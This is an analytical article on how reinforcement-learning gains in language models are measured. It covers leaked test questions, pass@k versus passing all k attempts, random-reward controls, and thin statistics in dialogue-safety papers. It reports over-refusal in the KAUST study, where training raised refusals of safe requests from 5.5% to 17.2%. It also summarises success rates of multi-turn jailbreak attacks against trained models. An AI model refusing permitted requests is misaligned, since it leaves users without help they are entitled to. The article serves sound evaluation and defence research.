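Tu and colleagues tested for leaked questions by giving models only the first 80% of each problem and checking whether they still produced the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58% of MATH500 and 52.5% of AMC'23 correctly, but none of AIME'25, which was newer. A small Llama model answered 2.8% of MATH500 correctly and none of the other two.

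The 58% is striking because the same Qwen model scores only about 64% when it sees the whole question. But AIME'25 is also a much harder test. The model gets about 9% right on it with complete questions, so its score of zero with partial questions is weaker evidence than it looks.

In a before-and-after comparison, both versions of the model were trained on the same leaked questions. Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the leak only if it raised both scores equally. Reinforcement learning could make the model recall memorised answers more reliably, producing a gain that would not carry over to new questions.

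### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c are correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The test score is the average over all questions.

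Comparing pass@1 with pass@k gives some indication of what training changed. If pass@1 rises while pass@k stays the same, the model has probably become more consistent at finding answers it could already produce. If pass@k rises as well, the model is solving questions that repeated sampling seldom solved before. Pass@k at a high k gives little information on tests with few possible answers. For example, random guessing on true-or-false questions gives a pass@10 of 99.9%.

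Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR's gain on AIME'24 shrank with more attempts, from 9.0 points in pass@1 to 0.6 in pass@5 and 0.2 in pass@10. On AIME'25 the gain shrank less, from 4.4 points to 3.6 and 2.2. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions gained more on AIME'24 in pass@10 (13.5 points) than in pass@1 (5.7 points).

Researchers disagree about how general the first pattern is. Tu and colleagues cite some studies in which untrained models caught up with trained ones when both had the same number of attempts, and others in which long reinforcement learning runs produced solutions that sampling from the untrained model did not. Some studies also found larger gains when success required valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

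#### Why safety needs a different count

Pass@k suits mathematics, but an attacker may need only one harmful reply. The relevant measure for adversarial dialogue is therefore the chance of passing all k attempts, estimated as C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an untrained model has a 50% chance of passing each of 60 dialogues on any attempt. After training, it always passes 39 and always fails the other 21.

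| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a single attempt | 50% | 65% |
| Passes at least one of ten attempts | 99.9% | 65% |
| Passes all ten attempts | 0.1% | 65% |

Training appears to have done great harm when measured by pass@10, although the trained model is far safer against a persistent attacker. A paper that borrows pass@k from mathematics therefore has to state whether a "pass" is a success for the model or for the attacker.

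### When a meaningless reward seems to work

If random rewards really can improve a model, a gain alone doesn't show that the reward taught the intended behaviour. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with several kinds of reward to test when such results occur, in *Mirage or Method?*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500 and two reasoning tests: Operation, a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and BBH, a collection of multi-step problems.

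| Reward | Qwen 7B, MATH500 | Qwen 7B, Operation | Qwen 7B, BBH | Llama 8B, MATH500 | Llama 8B, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.8 | 27.2 | 45.2 | 32.5 | 60.4 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 76.0 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 32.7 | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 30.3 | 26.4 | 70.0 |

Correct rewards helped in every column. Random and incorrect rewards helped only in some, and Wu and colleagues argue that these were the ones where the untrained model already had a high pass@k. Pass@1 would not have predicted this pattern, since Qwen's pass@1 was higher on BBH than on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score and almost doubled its Operation score.

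Leaked questions can't easily explain the results on Operation. Neither model reproduced the missing text of any Operation question when given part of it, whereas Qwen completed 40% of MATH500 questions word for word from the first 80% of each.

The study's own baseline also needs scrutiny, because it put untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH500, while Hochlehnert's team measured 64.6%. Against that higher score, correct rewards would have raised accuracy by about 6 points and random rewards would have lowered it by 7, though a different procedure might also have raised the trained models' scores. The two groups' baselines on AMC'23 are close, at 31.0% and 30.0%, and random rewards raised the score there to 45.7%. Part of the gain from random rewards may still come from formatting, since a reward for the correct format alone raised the MATH500 score by 14.5 points, almost as much as random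 rewards did.

As a control in dialogue training, a developer could train a second copy of the model with random rewards, then test the untrained model and both trained copies on the same dialogues. If the randomly rewarded copy also improved, the other copy's gain would not be evidence that the intended reward had taught it to resist manipulation.

### How dialogue papers report their gains

Recent papers on dialogue training often use large test sets and compare several methods, but they report uncertainty less thoroughly. The table covers AT-GRPO's test with difficult users and two unrelated 2026 papers that share the name TRACE.

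| Paper | Size of test | Runs averaged | Interval or spread in main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-GRPO, difficult users | Not stated | Three | None |
| *TRACE*, Texas A&M University | 120 harmful requests per attack | Not stated | None |
| *TRACE*, King Abdullah University (KAUST) | About 4,080 items in seven protocols | Five | None |

None of these results comes with a paired test.

#### AT-GRPO and difficult users

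Five experts played four kinds of difficult users and rated a 14-billion-parameter model on a scale from 1 to 4. "Imitation only" is the model before reinforcement learning, and GRPO is the standard method that AT-GRPO modifies.

| Type of user | Imitation only | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 3.56 | 3.68 | 3.76 |
| Aggressive | 3.76 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Jailbreak | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
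| High-risk | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.95 |

The paper describes AT-GRPO as consistently better across all types of user, but AT-GRPO ties with GRPO on two of the four. Scores for high-risk users, who express severe distress or an intention to harm themselves, could have risen by only 0.08, and jailbreak scores could not have risen at all.

Without the number of conversations, readers can't tell whether the largest gain, from 3.56 to 3.76, exceeds the noise. If the differences between matched conversations had a standard deviation of 0.6, that gain would reach significance with about 35 independent pairs. The 0.08-point lead over GRPO would need more than 200. Five experts also can't provide 200 independent ratings, because each expert plays the user and scores in their own way.

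The main results use average conversation length, a measure close to the training reward. With the simulated user, it rose from 4.11 exchanges with GRPO to 5.23 with AT-GRPO, or 27%. When experts talked to the models without knowing which was which, it rose from 4.60 to 4.95, or 8%, less than a third of the relative gain with the simulated user.

The AT-GRPO paper also gives an overall human score that rises from 3.24 for the imitation-only model to 3.36. That score is the average of four ratings on the 4-point scale and the conversation length in exchanges. The average of the ratings alone rises from 2.92 to 2.97, and the engagement rating falls slightly.

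#### Two papers called TRACE

The Texas A&M study trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about manipulation before each reply. Across seven kinds of multi-turn attack, the average success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. A drop of that size on 120 requests leaves little doubt that the trained model resists these attacks better. The requests were not in the training data, and two of the attacks were new to the model. A Qwen model showed a similar drop, which is evidence that the method works on more than one model.

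The measured gain from reinforcement learning depends on which model is used as the baseline. The researchers first trained Llama on example responses, which cut the attack success rate to 29.0%. Reinforcement learning then cut it to 14.5%, which is about a quarter of the total improvement over the original Llama.

Some finer comparisons rest on very few requests. *TRACE* counts a win over a rival defence on one attack where the success rates were 19.2% and 20.0%, a difference of one request in 120. On another attack, it reports that training multiplied the attacker's effort per successful jailbreak by 122, but only two attacks succeeded against the trained model. With the same average effort per attempt, the multiplier would have been about 81 if three had succeeded and about 244 if one had.

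The same study reports repeated attempts well. Against an automated single-turn attacker, training reduced the share of requests that succeeded within three attempts from 67.5% to 11.7%, and within ten attempts from 90.8% to 38.3%. A reader who saw only the three-attempt result would overestimate the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

The KAUST study used preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another, instead of reinforcement learning. It reports that its method had the lowest attack success rate in all 35 combinations of model and attack. But all seven multi-turn results it lists for the untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the untrained eight-billion-parameter Llama model, probably because of a copying error. The gain from training is therefore unknown for at least one of the two models,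 although comparisons between the trained versions don't depend on the untrained results.

Safety gains can also come from refusing too much, the opposite of the drop in abstentions on factual questions. In the KAUST paper, the Llama model's refusal rate on safe requests rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting reduced it to 12.2% but raised the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 31.3%. The paper's main results table reports side effects using two multiple-choice tests, which can't detect refusals of safe requests. The Texas A&M study's main table includes compliance with harmless requests, which stayed at about 93% on average.

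#### Prospects for re-testing dialogue results

The independent re-evaluations described above all used questions with checkable answers. Re-testing a dialogue result is harder because the conversations depend on an attacker and a judge, which are often commercial models that their developers later replace. Another team may be unable to recreate the original test even if it has the trained model.

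Saved conversations avoid part of this problem. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release trained models and the individual outputs behind every reported score. For a dialogue study, those outputs would let other teams apply a new judge, count the discordant pairs and calculate a paired interval. They would also help teams spot a copied row. The Texas A&M researchers have released their model, code and data, so others can run new attacks on the model.
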